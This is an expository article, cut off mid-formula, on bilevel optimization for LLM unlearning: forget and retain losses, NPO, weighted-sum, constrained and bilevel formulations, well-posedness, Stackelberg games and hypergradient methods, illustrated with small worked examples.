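# Bilevel optimization and safety fine-tuning that must preserve capabilities

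## Two training goals, one model, and what a well-posed problem is

A bilevel optimization problem is to find the best value of one objective among the points that are already optimal for another. Economists encountered such problems in the 1930s. AI safety researchers now use them when a developer wants to change one thing about a language model and leave everything else alone. A typical goal is to remove whatever would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge of biology and computing.

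*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three grades to decide what a model should keep. The model should keep general facts, such as what mitochondria do. It should lose expert knowledge close to the danger, such as protocols for reconstructing a virus, and recipes for actual weapons. A public test cannot contain those recipes, so the benchmark covers only the expert grade, expecting that a model without expert knowledge will be unable to produce the recipes either. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse, but attackers have found prompts that get around refusals. Such prompts cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. The drawback of removing knowledge is that people who defend computer networks need much of what attackers need, so Li and colleagues suggest keeping an unrestricted model for approved users.

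### Losses, gradients and two sets of text

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights and written θ. Given a text x, it assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to each possible continuation y. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some text. The standard loss is −log π_θ(y|x), where y is the right continuation. It is zero when the model gives y probability one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from an already trained model, θ₀, with less text and a narrower aim.

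In most current work, unlearning is fine-tuning with two sets of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains data on which the model should still perform well. Each set has its own loss. The retention loss, L_r, is normally the standard loss averaged over the retain set. Here, a lower forgetting loss, L_f, means more forgetting, so a developer wants both losses to be low.

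*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining from scratch on the retain set alone as the best approach by definition, though often an intractable one. Researchers still use the retrained model as a reference in small experiments, and two of the three standard benchmarks depend on it.

- TOFU: Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, and the benchmark measures how closely a model that must forget some of them matches one that never trained on them, and how well it still answers other questions.
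- MUSE: Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, score the removal of news articles or the Harry Potter books on six criteria: verbatim recall, factual recall, traces of membership in the training data, performance on the retain set, larger forget sets and repeated requests.
- WMDP measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and researchers report it beside accuracy on general tests.

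These benchmarks reward different things. On TOFU and MUSE, the goal is to match a particular reference model, so a model can forget too much. An abnormally high loss on a forgotten article lets an outsider infer that the article was once in the training data, and Lee and colleagues count that as a privacy failure, as they do a loss that is too low. WMDP has no reference model to match, and lower accuracy is better, down to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. "Forget as much as possible" therefore describes the request about weapons fairly well, but not the request about somebody's private records. This matters below because some formulations maximize forgetting and others aim for a set amount.

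### Two forget losses

The simplest forget loss turns ordinary training upside down. Training on a text raises its log-probability, so forgetting it should mean lowering that log-probability:

$$L_f^{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, here over the forget set. The method is called gradient ascent because minimizing this quantity is the same as maximizing the standard loss. Its weakness is that the quantity has no minimum. As the probability of the forget text goes to zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so further training can always lower it. Zhang and colleagues also show for a simple classifier that an example the model already gets wrong still contributes a gradient of roughly constant size. In their experiments on language models, gradient ascent soon produced gibberish, a failure they call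 catastrophic collapse.

Their replacement, negative preference optimization or NPO, comes from a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse ones, and treats the forget text as such:

$$L_f^{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

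Here π₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a positive constant that the user picks. The 1 inside the logarithm makes the difference: the loss can no longer fall below zero. (Whether any finite setting of the weights reaches that zero is another matter, and it becomes important for methods that put forgetting first.) The gradient of NPO is the gradient of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by

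$$W=\frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start π_θ equals π₀, so W is 1 and the two methods produce gradients of the same size. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, and training has cut the probability of a passage by a factor of e⁵⁰, as happens when each of fifty tokens becomes e times less likely. W is then about 0.013, and the passage has little further effect on the weights. As β approaches zero, the damping disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

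Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, under conditions that keep the forget examples nearly unrelated to one another, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO still diverges, but more slowly, and they think some divergence may be unavoidable. The slower divergence helped in practice. When they asked a seven-billion-parameter model to forget a tenth of TOFU, NPO with an added retain loss was the only method that forgot meaningfully, by the benchmark's statistical test, and kept most of the model's usefulness.

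### Four ways to combine the goals

With two losses in hand, a developer still has to say what is to happen when they conflict. The most common answer is to add them up:

$$\min_\theta\; L_f(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta).$$

The user must specify the weight λ. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this weighted sum as the mainstream formulation, and its great advantage is that any standard training code can handle it. But λ is hard to choose because the two losses have no natural common scale, and the right value changes with the task. With the weight on the NPO term held at 1, Zhang and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 5 to forget half of TOFU and 12 to forget nine tenths of it. More weight on retention doesn't always reduce forgetting. When the task was to forget a tenth of TOFU, the forget score improved as they raised λ from 0 to 2 and got worse only between 2 and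 5. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the fact inside it, which is also how a retrained model would behave.

A constraint with a tolerance replaces the exchange rate by a limit. Write F for the objective to improve, G for the objective to protect and G* for the lowest value that G can take:

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\theta)\le G^*+\varepsilon.$$

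The user must choose which of the two losses is G and set the tolerance ε in G's units. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) use the retain loss as G. They measure the tolerance from the original model's retain loss, L_r(θ₀), instead of from the minimum. The retain loss may exceed L_r(θ₀) by a chosen fraction, so if L_r(θ₀) is 0.50 and the fraction is a tenth, any loss up to 0.55 is acceptable. They start from the original model's loss because that model is already good on the retain set. Minimizing a weighted sum would keep pushing the retain loss down, which risks overfitting and interferes with forgetting. Their algorithm raises the weight on the retain loss while the model is over the limit and lowers that weight, possibly to zero, while the model is under it.

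*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) puts the constraint on forgetting instead. It minimizes the retain loss while requiring the standard prediction loss on the forget set to be at least some threshold α. In the sign convention used here, where L_f is the gradient-ascent loss, this means L_f ≤ −α. Once the model stays past the threshold, the algorithm can switch off the forgetting term. The aim is to forget enough but no more than necessary, which suits requests where forgetting too much is a fault. However, this constraint doesn't limit the damage to retained capabilities. The constraint of Entesari and colleagues does, but it doesn't require any particular amount of forgetting.

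If the tolerance shrinks to nothing, the constraint turns into a simple bilevel problem:

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} G(\theta').$$

Here arg min is the solution set, meaning all points where the lower-level objective G takes its lowest value. F is the upper-level objective, and "simple" means that both objectives depend on the same variable. The user only has to specify which goal comes first, and either order is equally easy to write down. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, put forgetting at the lower level and retention at the upper. They argue that developers usually make a model unlearn because a law or a safety requirement obliges them to, so failing to forget is unacceptable, while some loss of quality is tolerable.

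This formulation is attractive because it has no λ to tune, but it rules out any model whose forget loss is even a billionth above the minimum, however much better that model is at everything else. Choi and colleagues object that methods of this kind set no level at which forgetting is sufficient. For privacy requests the objection seems right, because a retrained model does not have the lowest possible forget loss. A simple bilevel problem can help retention only by choosing among the minimizers of G, so if G has exactly one, F has no effect on the solution.

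A general bilevel problem gives the upper level a variable of its own:

$$\min_{x}\; F(x,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} G(x,\theta').$$

The user must specify the variable x, both objectives and, if the lower level can have several solutions, a rule for ties. Here x is typically something a developer sets before training, and θ is the result of training. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the example of tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Jia and colleagues describe a lower level closer to unlearning, in which each training example has a weight wᵢ and the trained model is a function of those weights. Setting every weight to one gives the original model, and changing the weights on the forget set to zero gives the model retrained without it. Adding an upper-level objective, such as the safety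 of the resulting model, makes the choice of training data a bilevel problem.

The last two formulations are easy to confuse because papers call both "bilevel". In the simple problem, one optimizer chooses θ, and it can choose only among solutions that tie at the lower level. In the general problem, changing x moves the whole set of lower-level solutions, so the upper level has influence even when there are no ties.

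### What it takes for a problem to have an answer

A model that solves one of these formulas may not exist. Jacques Hadamard raised the same difficulty about the equations of physics in *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (1915), where he asked what makes a problem "correctly set". If we prescribe the temperature over the whole surface of a solid body, there is exactly one solution for the steady temperature inside. If we instead prescribe both the temperature and its rate of change across one patch of the surface and work inwards, an error in the data too small to measure can completely change the solution or leave none. Hadamard wrote that such calculations "can have no meaning in their applications".

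Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only a little when the data change a little. Two equations in two unknowns can violate each condition. The pair x + y = 2 and x + y = 2.001 has no solution. If the second equation is also x + y = 2, every point on that line is a solution. If the second equation is changed slightly to x + 1.001y = 2, the only solution is x = 2, y = 0, but if it is changed to x + 1.001y = 2.001, the only solution is x = 1, y = 1. Both solutions stay the same if the thousandths are replaced by millionths. However small the change to the second equation, its exact form can put the solution anywhere on the line.

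A lower-level loss that many settings of the weights minimize equally well resembles the doubled equation. In a simple bilevel problem, the upper level chooses among these minimizers. A slightly different sample of documents may tilt the loss so that only one corner of the set still minimizes it, whatever the upper-level objective would have favoured. The ties that give the upper level a choice can therefore make the problem unstable.

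A strictly unique θ is too much to expect for neural networks, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes θ but not the function the model computes. A more sensible requirement is that all the solutions do equally well on whatever the developer cares about, including things that neither loss measures.

Hadamard's conditions don't address whether an algorithm can find the solution, which matters in training. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every function at both levels is linear, so they have no efficient general method unless P equals NP. Pujara and Sinha trace the difficulty to the set of admissible points, which is often non-convex and may be disconnected. Language models are far from linear, and the guarantees for them are weaker. Entesari and colleagues show that their constrained problem and the easier one their algorithm works on have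 the same optimal value if the losses are convex in the model's output probabilities. They concede that this may fail when the search is over weights, and rely on large models being expressive enough for the two values to be close. Reisizadeh and colleagues require only that the gradient of the forget loss be zero at θ, rather than that θ minimize the loss. Such a stationary point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

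An algorithm can also return a usable model from a problem that has no solution. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget one per cent of TOFU, the forget score peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. A developer who stops at the sixth step may be content with the result, but the stopping rule selected that model, not the formula. Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern across tasks in when to stop.

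### Leaders and followers

The idea of one optimization inside another comes from economics. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg modified an older model of two companies that sell the same product, in which the price falls as total output rises. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) gives an example in which the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus total output. If each company takes the other's output as given, each produces 4 units and earns 16. In Stackelberg's version, one company, the leader, anticipates how the other, the follower, will respond. The leader then produces 6 units and earns 18, and the follower's best response is to produce 3, which earns it 9. The leader's decision is the upper level of the problem, and the follower's is the lower level. Optimization researchers took up this structure four decades later, when Bracken and McGill studied it at the Institute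 for Defense Analyses in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (1973). A companion paper on defense applications followed in 1974.

Stackelberg's market is well behaved because the follower has exactly one best reply to every quantity the leader might choose. Salas calls the general bilevel problem ill-posed when it lacks this property. If the follower has several equally good replies, the leader's profit has no definite value until someone decides whether ties are broken in the leader's favour (the optimistic reading) or against the leader (the pessimistic reading).

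## A one-variable game in which ties decide the answer

A game in which each player picks one number shows how much that rule can matter. The leader picks any number x, and the follower then picks a number y between 0 and 1. The leader wants to minimize F = x² + y², and the follower wants to minimize G = xy. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) takes the example from a 1987 paper on Stackelberg games by Lucchetti, Mignanego and Pieri.

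The follower minimizes the product xy, so it picks y = 0 when x is positive and y = 1 when x is negative. When x is 0, the product is 0 for every y, so every y from 0 to 1 is a best reply. The hyper-objective, which is F as a function of x once the follower has replied, therefore depends on the reading only at x = 0.

| Leader's choice | Best replies | F, optimistic reading | F, pessimistic reading |
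|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | y = 0 | x² | x² |
| x = 0 | every y from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x < 0 | y = 1 | x² + 1 | x² + 1 |

On the optimistic reading the follower answers x = 0 with y = 0, so x = 0 is the solution and its value is 0. On the pessimistic reading the follower answers x = 0 with y = 1, and the leader gets 1. The leader does better with x = 0.1, which gives 0.01, and better still with x = 0.01, which gives 0.0001. These values approach 0, but no x reaches it, because the only candidate was x = 0. The pessimistic problem has an infimum of 0 and no solution. (The pessimistic follower still puts G first, and harms the leader only when doing so costs nothing. An attacker who sets out to do harm is a different lower-level problem.)

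A leader who accepts an objective value of 0.0001 can choose x = 0.01, so the lack of a perfect choice matters little. The jump next to the optimistic solution is more troubling. At x = −0.001, the follower gains only 0.001 by picking y = 1 instead of y = 0, but this raises the leader's objective by 1. The same problem appears if the follower's objective is really (x − δ)y for some small positive δ, which moves the tie to x = δ. An optimistic leader who knows about the change picks x = δ and gets δ², hardly worse than before, while a leader who stays at x = 0 gets 1. The optimistic problem counts as well-posed in Hadamard's sense under this change, because its solution moves only by δ, even though the old solution performs terribly on the new problem.

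### Why the pessimistic reading needs more

A function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum if it is lower semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never higher than the values it approaches nearby. Jumps are allowed if the function takes the lower value at the jump. The optimistic hyper-objective in the game takes the lower value, 0, at x = 0. The pessimistic one is 1 there, but its values just to the right approach 0, so it is not lower semicontinuous.

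Salas proves that an optimistic solution exists if the leader's choices form a non-empty, closed and bounded set, F is lower semicontinuous, G is continuous, and the follower's permitted replies form a closed and bounded set that is never empty and varies continuously with x. The proof uses the fact that a limit of best replies is again a best reply. If another reply were strictly better at the limit, a permitted reply close to it would already have been better before the limit was reached. The pairs (x, y) in which y is a best reply to x therefore form a closed and bounded set, and an optimistic leader minimizes F over that set.

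A pessimistic leader also needs the converse, called lower semicontinuity of the solution set: every best reply at x must be a limit of best replies at nearby choices. The game violates this at x = 0, where y = 1 is a best reply even though 0 is the only best reply at every positive x, however small. The worst case therefore jumps upwards at the point the leader is approaching. Pujara and Sinha state both existence theorems for smooth problems on a closed and bounded region. The optimistic theorem requires a regularity condition on the constraints, and the pessimistic theorem requires a lower semicontinuous solution set, which is awkward to check because it concerns the problem's solutions rather than its data.

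Salas gives two settings in which the property holds. In the first, the follower has linear constraints and a linear objective whose coefficients the leader cannot change. The game falls outside this setting because G is linear in y but its coefficient is x, which the leader chooses. In the second, the follower accepts any reply within a tolerance ε of the best. For this setting, Salas proves that a solution exists when G is continuous and strictly convex in y (its graph in y contains no straight segment), the permitted replies form a convex set that varies continuously with x, and the sets involved are again closed and bounded.

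G is not strictly convex in the game, but a tolerance helps there too, and the effect is easy to calculate. For positive x, the follower now accepts any y up to ε/x, or up to 1 if that is smaller. The worst case for the leader is x² + 1 when x is at most ε, and

$$x^2+\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{x}\right)^2$$

when x is larger. This sum is lowest at x = √ε, where it equals 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the leader picks x = 0.1 and can count on 0.02 or less. So the pessimistic problem has a solution once the follower is slightly careless, and the solution is a safety margin.

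Pessimistic problems also have a reputation for being harder to solve, since finding the worst of the follower's best replies adds a third optimization between the other two. In *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, Stein and Zemkoho (2026) think this reputation may be undeserved. They replace the middle optimization with its dual, an equivalent problem that bounds it from the other side, to get an ordinary single-level problem. For one class of problems, the result is a quadratic program that existing software can solve. That class requires F to be concave in y and the follower's objective to be linear with fixed coefficients, and the game meets neither condition. A weakness of the reformulation is that, under their assumptions, the usual second-order test for confirming a local minimum fails at every candidate.

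### The standard cure and its gradient

Most of the theory avoids these difficulties by ruling ties out. A function of y is strongly convex if it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount μ > 0, like a bowl without a flat part. It then has exactly one minimizer, and the two readings agree. Adding μy²/2 to the follower's objective makes the game strongly convex: G = xy + μy²/2. The best reply is still 0 for positive x and 1 for x below −μ, but in between it is y = −x/μ. The hyper-objective, written φ, becomes

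$$\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}x^2 & x\ge 0\\[2pt] \left(1+\dfrac{1}{\mu^2}\right)x^2 & -\mu\le x\le 0\\[2pt] x^2+1 & x\le-\mu.\end{cases}$$

The jump is now a ramp, and x = 0 is the solution without any rule for ties. But with μ = 0.01, the ramp climbs from 0 to about 1 as x moves by 0.01, so a leader who misses x = 0 by that much is no better off than before. Although any positive μ removes the ambiguity, μ must be sizeable to remove the sensitivity to small errors in x.

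A unique reply also gives the hyper-objective a gradient, so a leader can improve x by small steps. Suppose that y is unrestricted, G is strongly convex in y, and both objectives are smooth enough. Write y*(x) for the best reply. Because it minimizes G, the slope of G in y is zero there for every x:

$$\nabla_y G\big(x,y^*(x)\big)=0.$$

Now let x change a little. The slope must stay at zero, so the direct effect of x on it and the effect through y* have to cancel:

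$$\nabla^2_{yx}G+\nabla^2_{yy}G\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0.$$

Here ∇²_yy G is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how G curves in y. Strong convexity guarantees that the Hessian has an inverse, so one can solve for the follower's reaction:

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx}=-\left[\nabla^2_{yy}G\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{yx}G.$$

This step is the implicit function theorem, so called because the equation defines y* without giving a formula for it. Finally, F depends on x both directly and through y*, and the chain rule adds up the two effects:

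$$\nabla\varphi(x)=\nabla_xF-\nabla^2_{xy}G\left[\nabla^2_{yy}G\right]^{-1}\nabla_yF.$$

On the ramp, ∇_xF = 2x, ∇²_xy G = 1, ∇²_yy G = μ and ∇_yF = 2y = −2x/μ. The formula gives 2x + 2x/μ², which matches the slope of (1 + 1/μ²)x². In the original game, the Hessian ∇²_yy G is zero and has no inverse, so the formula can't be used.

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries. Practical methods therefore never write it down. Some compute only its product with a chosen vector. Another, called F²BA, uses nothing but ordinary gradients. It finds one reply z that minimizes G and a second reply y that minimizes σF + G for a small positive σ, and then estimates the gradient as

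$$\nabla_xF(x,y)+\frac{\nabla_xG(x,y)-\nabla_xG(x,z)}{\sigma}.$$

On the ramp, this equals 2x + 2x/(μ(μ + 2σ)), which approaches the exact slope as σ shrinks. The estimate is good only if σ is small compared with μ, so a flatter lower level requires a smaller σ.

### How badly a convex lower level can behave

Training a neural network is not a strongly convex problem. Plain convexity, which allows flat stretches, would not rule out a jump, since the game's lower level is convex. Chen and colleagues trace the jump to the solution set. They define the distance between two sets as the farthest that a point in either set can be from the other set. In the game, the solution set is {0} when x is slightly above 0 and the whole interval from 0 to 1 when x is 0. The distance between these sets is 1, however small the positive x is. They prove that when solution sets are non-empty, closed and bounded,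 the hyper-objective is continuous for every continuous F exactly when the solution set changes continuously under this distance. A developer who wants to be free to change the upper-level goal without risking a jump therefore has to ensure that the lower-level solution set changes continuously.

A tie-breaking rule does not always help. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, build a switch from polynomials. In its simplest form, the follower picks w between 0 and 1 and any number z, and the objectives are

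$$G=(1-xz)^2-xw,\qquad F=xwz.$$

For fixed x, G is convex in w and z. If x is positive, the best reply is w = 1 and z = 1/x, and F is 1. If x is negative, the best reply has w = 0, and F is 0. At x = 0 every reply ties, but F is 0 for all of them, so the optimistic and pessimistic readings agree. The hyper-objective still jumps from 0 to 1. By adding up such switches, each multiplied by a polynomial, Bolte and colleagues obtain every function that consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, with any number of jumps. If the lower level need not be convex, the hyper-objective can be almost any lower semicontinuous function, even when the objectives are infinitely smooth and unconstrained. The only restriction is that the points where the function is finite form a closed set.

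Bolte and colleagues also prove that bilevel problems with polynomial objectives are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which is as discouraging for computing time. The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty. Anyone given a solution to an NP problem can check it quickly, but checking a proposed pair (x, y) in a bilevel problem includes checking that no other reply gives a lower G, which may itself be hard. Even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly would not be enough to solve bilevel problems efficiently, unless the ranking collapses, which complexity theorists do not expect. These results concern worst cases, constructed to be difficult, and do not imply that a particular training problem is hopeless. Bolte and colleagues conclude that we have to assume some regularity of the lower level, and the practical question is how little regularity is enough.

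A gradient method can fail even when the follower's best reply is unique. In another construction by Chen and colleagues, the follower controls a chain of q numbers. G, which does not depend on x, pulls the first number towards 1/√q and every later number towards its neighbour, so at the minimum they all equal 1/√q. If the whole chain starts at zero, a gradient method can make only one more number nonzero with each step. F multiplies (x + 1)² by a quantity that depends only on the second half of the chain and stays at zero until those numbers move. Until then F has no slope in x, and the method leaves x at its starting value of 0, although the hyper-objective is (x + 1)²/2 and its minimum is at x = −1. Chen and colleagues make the chain twice as long as the total number of lower-level steps, so the second half stays at zero and x never moves.

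About a dozen published bilevel methods get stuck in this way. The obstacle is specific to their kind of algorithm, because one could minimize this G directly by solving a system of linear equations. Language models allow no such shortcut, so the lower level must have a solution set that moves continuously and that an algorithm can get close to quickly.

### Flat bottoms and unique replies

One way to relax strong convexity is to keep the unique reply but let the bowl be flatter at the bottom. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, require G to rise above each of its tangents by at least a multiple of the distance to the power p. With p = 2 this is strong convexity, and larger values of p allow flatter bowls. Their simplest example has p = 4:

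$$G=\tfrac14y^4-y\sin x,\qquad F=y^3.$$

Setting the slope of G to zero gives y³ = sin x, so the best reply is the cube root of sin x. It is unique, but it changes very quickly near x = 0. Moving x from 0 to 0.001 moves y from 0 to 0.1. The Hessian, 3y², is zero at x = 0, so the standard formula, which inverts it, fails there. Wu and colleagues instead differentiate with respect to y^(p−1), which here is y³. The slope of G, y³ − sin x, changes at the constant rate 1 as y³ changes, so the new formula can invert that rate. It gives ∇φ = cos x, which is correct because φ = sin x.

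The repair works only for some choices of F. If the upper-level objective were x² + y², as in the game, the hyper-objective would be x² + (sin x)^(2/3), which has a sharp point at x = 0 and no gradient there. Wu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that F, too, has a bounded derivative with respect to y^(p−1). F must therefore be very flat in y wherever the reply is very sensitive to x, and a developer who chooses F for other reasons may not be able to meet this condition.

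Flatness also raises the bound on computation. With noisy gradients, making the gradient of the hyper-objective ten times smaller multiplies the bound by about 10^(5p−6), which is ten thousand for p = 2 and a hundred trillion for p = 4. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better method could improve on this bound for p above 2. Their method also requires knowing p in advance.

### Ties that leave a gradient

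The other way is to accept ties and ask for a well-shaped loss around them. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which Polyak and Łojasiewicz introduced independently in the 1960s, requires that for some μ > 0

$$\|\nabla_yG\|^2\;\ge\;2\mu\,(G-G^*),$$

where G* is the lowest value of G. The higher the loss is above its minimum, the steeper it must be. Gradient descent then cannot stall early, and with suitable steps it removes a fixed share of the remaining excess each time. The condition is popular in the theory of large neural networks because it allows many minimizers. The function y₂²/2 of two variables y₁ and y₂ satisfies it, although every point with y₂ = 0 is a minimizer.

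Chen and colleagues use that function to show that the condition does not guarantee that the hyper-objective has a gradient. Let F = xy₁, and let y₁ and y₂ stay between 0 and 1. G does not involve x, so the solution set is the same for every x. In the optimistic version, y₁ is 0 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative, so the hyper-objective is the smaller of x and 0, which has a kink at x = 0. Without the limits on y, the hyper-objective would be minus infinity for every x other than 0.

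They therefore adopt a stronger assumption from earlier work by Kwon and others, that σF + G must also satisfy the condition, with the same μ for every small σ. The example violates this assumption because the term σxy₁ has no minimum when y is unbounded. Under this assumption and some standard smoothness conditions, the solution set moves at a bounded rate and the hyper-objective has a well-behaved gradient. With exact gradients, F²BA then needs about a hundred times as many steps to make the gradient ten times smaller. Up to a logarithmic factor, this is the best possible rate for ordinary single-level problems. Ties alone therefore do not prevent efficient optimization. But the assumption now concerns both objectives together, and it is much harder to defend for a language model than the condition on G alone.

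Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-differentiate*, drop the assumption on the combination. They start from the observation that the minimizers of a neural network's loss often form a connected surface, or manifold. They assume a local version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which G is flat along the surface and curves upwards in every direction that leaves it. The upper level then picks the point on the surface where F is lowest. Masiha and colleagues prove that if this point is unique for every x in some neighbourhood, the hyper-objective has a continuous gradient there, however many minimizers G has:

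$$\nabla\varphi(x)=\nabla_xF-\nabla^2_{xy}G\left[\nabla^2_{yy}G\right]^{\dagger}\nabla_yF.$$

The only change is that the inverse is now a pseudoinverse, marked by the dagger. It inverts the curvature across the surface and ignores the flat directions along it. Ignoring them is harmless because F is already at its lowest point on the surface, so a small move along the surface doesn't change F to first order. We only need to account for how the surface itself shifts when x changes.

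The hyper-objective can fail to have a gradient where F has more than one minimizer among the lower-level solutions, as an example with a circle shows. Let the lower-level solutions be the points (y₁, y₂) on a circle of radius r = √(1 + x²), and let F = a(x)y₁ + y₂² for some function a. On the circle, F is lowest at the far left, (−r, 0), if a(x) is positive, and at the far right, (r, 0), if a(x) is negative, with value −r|a(x)| in both cases. If a(x) = x, the minimizer jumps from one end of the circle to the other as x passes through 0, and the hyper-objective has a kink there. Everywhere else the minimizer is unique and the gradient exists. Masiha and colleagues use a function a that is infinitely smooth but changes sign infinitely often near 0, which produces infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval. The radius varies smoothly with x, so the kinks come entirely from ties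 in F. They also find that when F is too flat along the solution surface around the minimizer, the gradient can exist but vary so abruptly that the usual guarantees for gradient methods fail.

Following the theorem, their algorithm draws many samples near the solution surface, keeps the one with the lowest F, and applies the formula at that point. In theory, the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. That dimension may be enormous for a model with billions of weights, in which case the guarantee is of no practical use. Masiha and colleagues tested a variant that needs less computation, using it to choose how much weight to give each source of data when fine-tuning a language model. With equal training budgets, it had the best scores on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, for all the models they tried. That is good evidence that deliberately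 selecting among tied solutions helps, though it doesn't show that the selected solution was the optimistic one.

### A follower who is almost right

All of these results suppose that the follower's reply is exact, or that its error shrinks as the computation goes on. Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, show what a tiny fixed error can do, even when the exact reply is unique. In their problem both sides maximize. The leader picks x₁ and x₂, say between 1 and 10 each. In the smallest version that defeats a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the follower picks eight numbers. The first six cannot be negative and must satisfy

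$$y_1+y_6=\tfrac12,\qquad y_1^2\le y_2,\quad y_2^2\le y_3,\quad\ldots,\quad y_5^2\le y_6.$$

If y₆ were 0, then y₅ would have to be 0, and so on back to y₁, and the sum could not be a half. So y₆ is positive. But it can be tiny, because each step squares the previous number. A half becomes a quarter, then a sixteenth, and after five squarings about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The other two numbers are y₇, between 0 and x₁, and y₈, between −x₂ and x₂. The follower maximizes y₁ − y₆(x₁ + x₂ − y₇ − y₈), and the leader maximizes x₁ − 2y₇ + y₈. Since y₆ is positive, the follower strictly prefers y₇ = x₁ and y₈ = x₂, even if only slightly. The leader then receives x₂ − x₁, so its best choice is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, which yields 9.

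Numerical software treats a constraint as satisfied if it holds to within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it accepts y₆ = 0 with y₁ exactly 1/2, because this violates the last inequality by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But when y₆ = 0, the follower is indifferent to y₇ and y₈, so a unique reply becomes a tie. An optimistic leader then picks x₁ = x₂ = 10 and expects 20, while a pessimistic one picks x₁ = x₂ = 1 and expects −2. Against a follower that optimizes exactly, both choices yield 0. Widening the leader's ranges can make the error arbitrarily large. A stricter tolerance helps little, because each extra link in the chain squares the tolerance needed to avoid the mistake.

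The problem has none of the usual warning signs, since its constraints form a convex set, all their coefficients are 1, and the exact problem has a single solution. Beck and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear constraints. They prove that when everything is linear, under mild conditions, an almost feasible and almost optimal answer lies close to a truly feasible one, at a distance proportional to the tolerance. They leave open whether convex lower levels are also safe.

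The follower here errs by breaking a constraint slightly, but a slightly suboptimal reply can hurt the leader just as much. In the one-variable game at x = 0.001, a follower who comes within 0.001 of the best G may pick y = 1, and the leader then loses 1. Training a language model always stops somewhat short of the lowest loss, so developers always face approximate followers like this one.

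## The same weights at both levels, in a small example

An example with a single weight shows how much a simple bilevel problem depends on the shape of its lower-level objective. Reisizadeh and colleagues use it to argue that a weighted sum of two losses cannot replace a bilevel problem:

$$\min_\theta\;(\theta-2)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\;|\theta'-1|+|\theta'+1|.$$

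The lower-level objective G equals 2 everywhere from −1 to 1 and rises with slope 2 on either side. The upper-level objective F is lowest at θ = 2, so the solution is the point in that interval closest to 2, which is θ = 1, where F is 1.

### A weight that is large enough

The alternative is to minimize F + λG, where λ is now the weight on the lower level. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that this problem and the bilevel one are not equivalent for an arbitrary λ. They correctly note that at λ = 0 the minimum is at θ = 2, outside the interval. They also write that as λ goes to infinity, G dominates and the solution can be any value in the interval, but this is a mistake. G is constant on the interval, so λG adds the same amount at every point there, however large λ is, and F still determines which of those points is best.

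To the right of θ = 1, the sum is (θ−2)² + 2λθ, and its slope, 2(θ−2) + 2λ, is zero at θ = 2 − λ. If λ is below 1, this point lies outside the interval and is the minimum. If λ is 1 or more, the sum rises everywhere to the right of 1, and the minimum is θ = 1. Ordinary training code could therefore solve this bilevel problem with any weight λ of at least 1, however large.

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the weighted sum the same solutions as the constrained problem. The penalty is exact here because G has a kink at the edge of the interval. More generally, G has sharp growth if, for some c > 0,

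$$G(\theta)-G^*\;\ge\;c\cdot\text{dist}(\theta,S),$$

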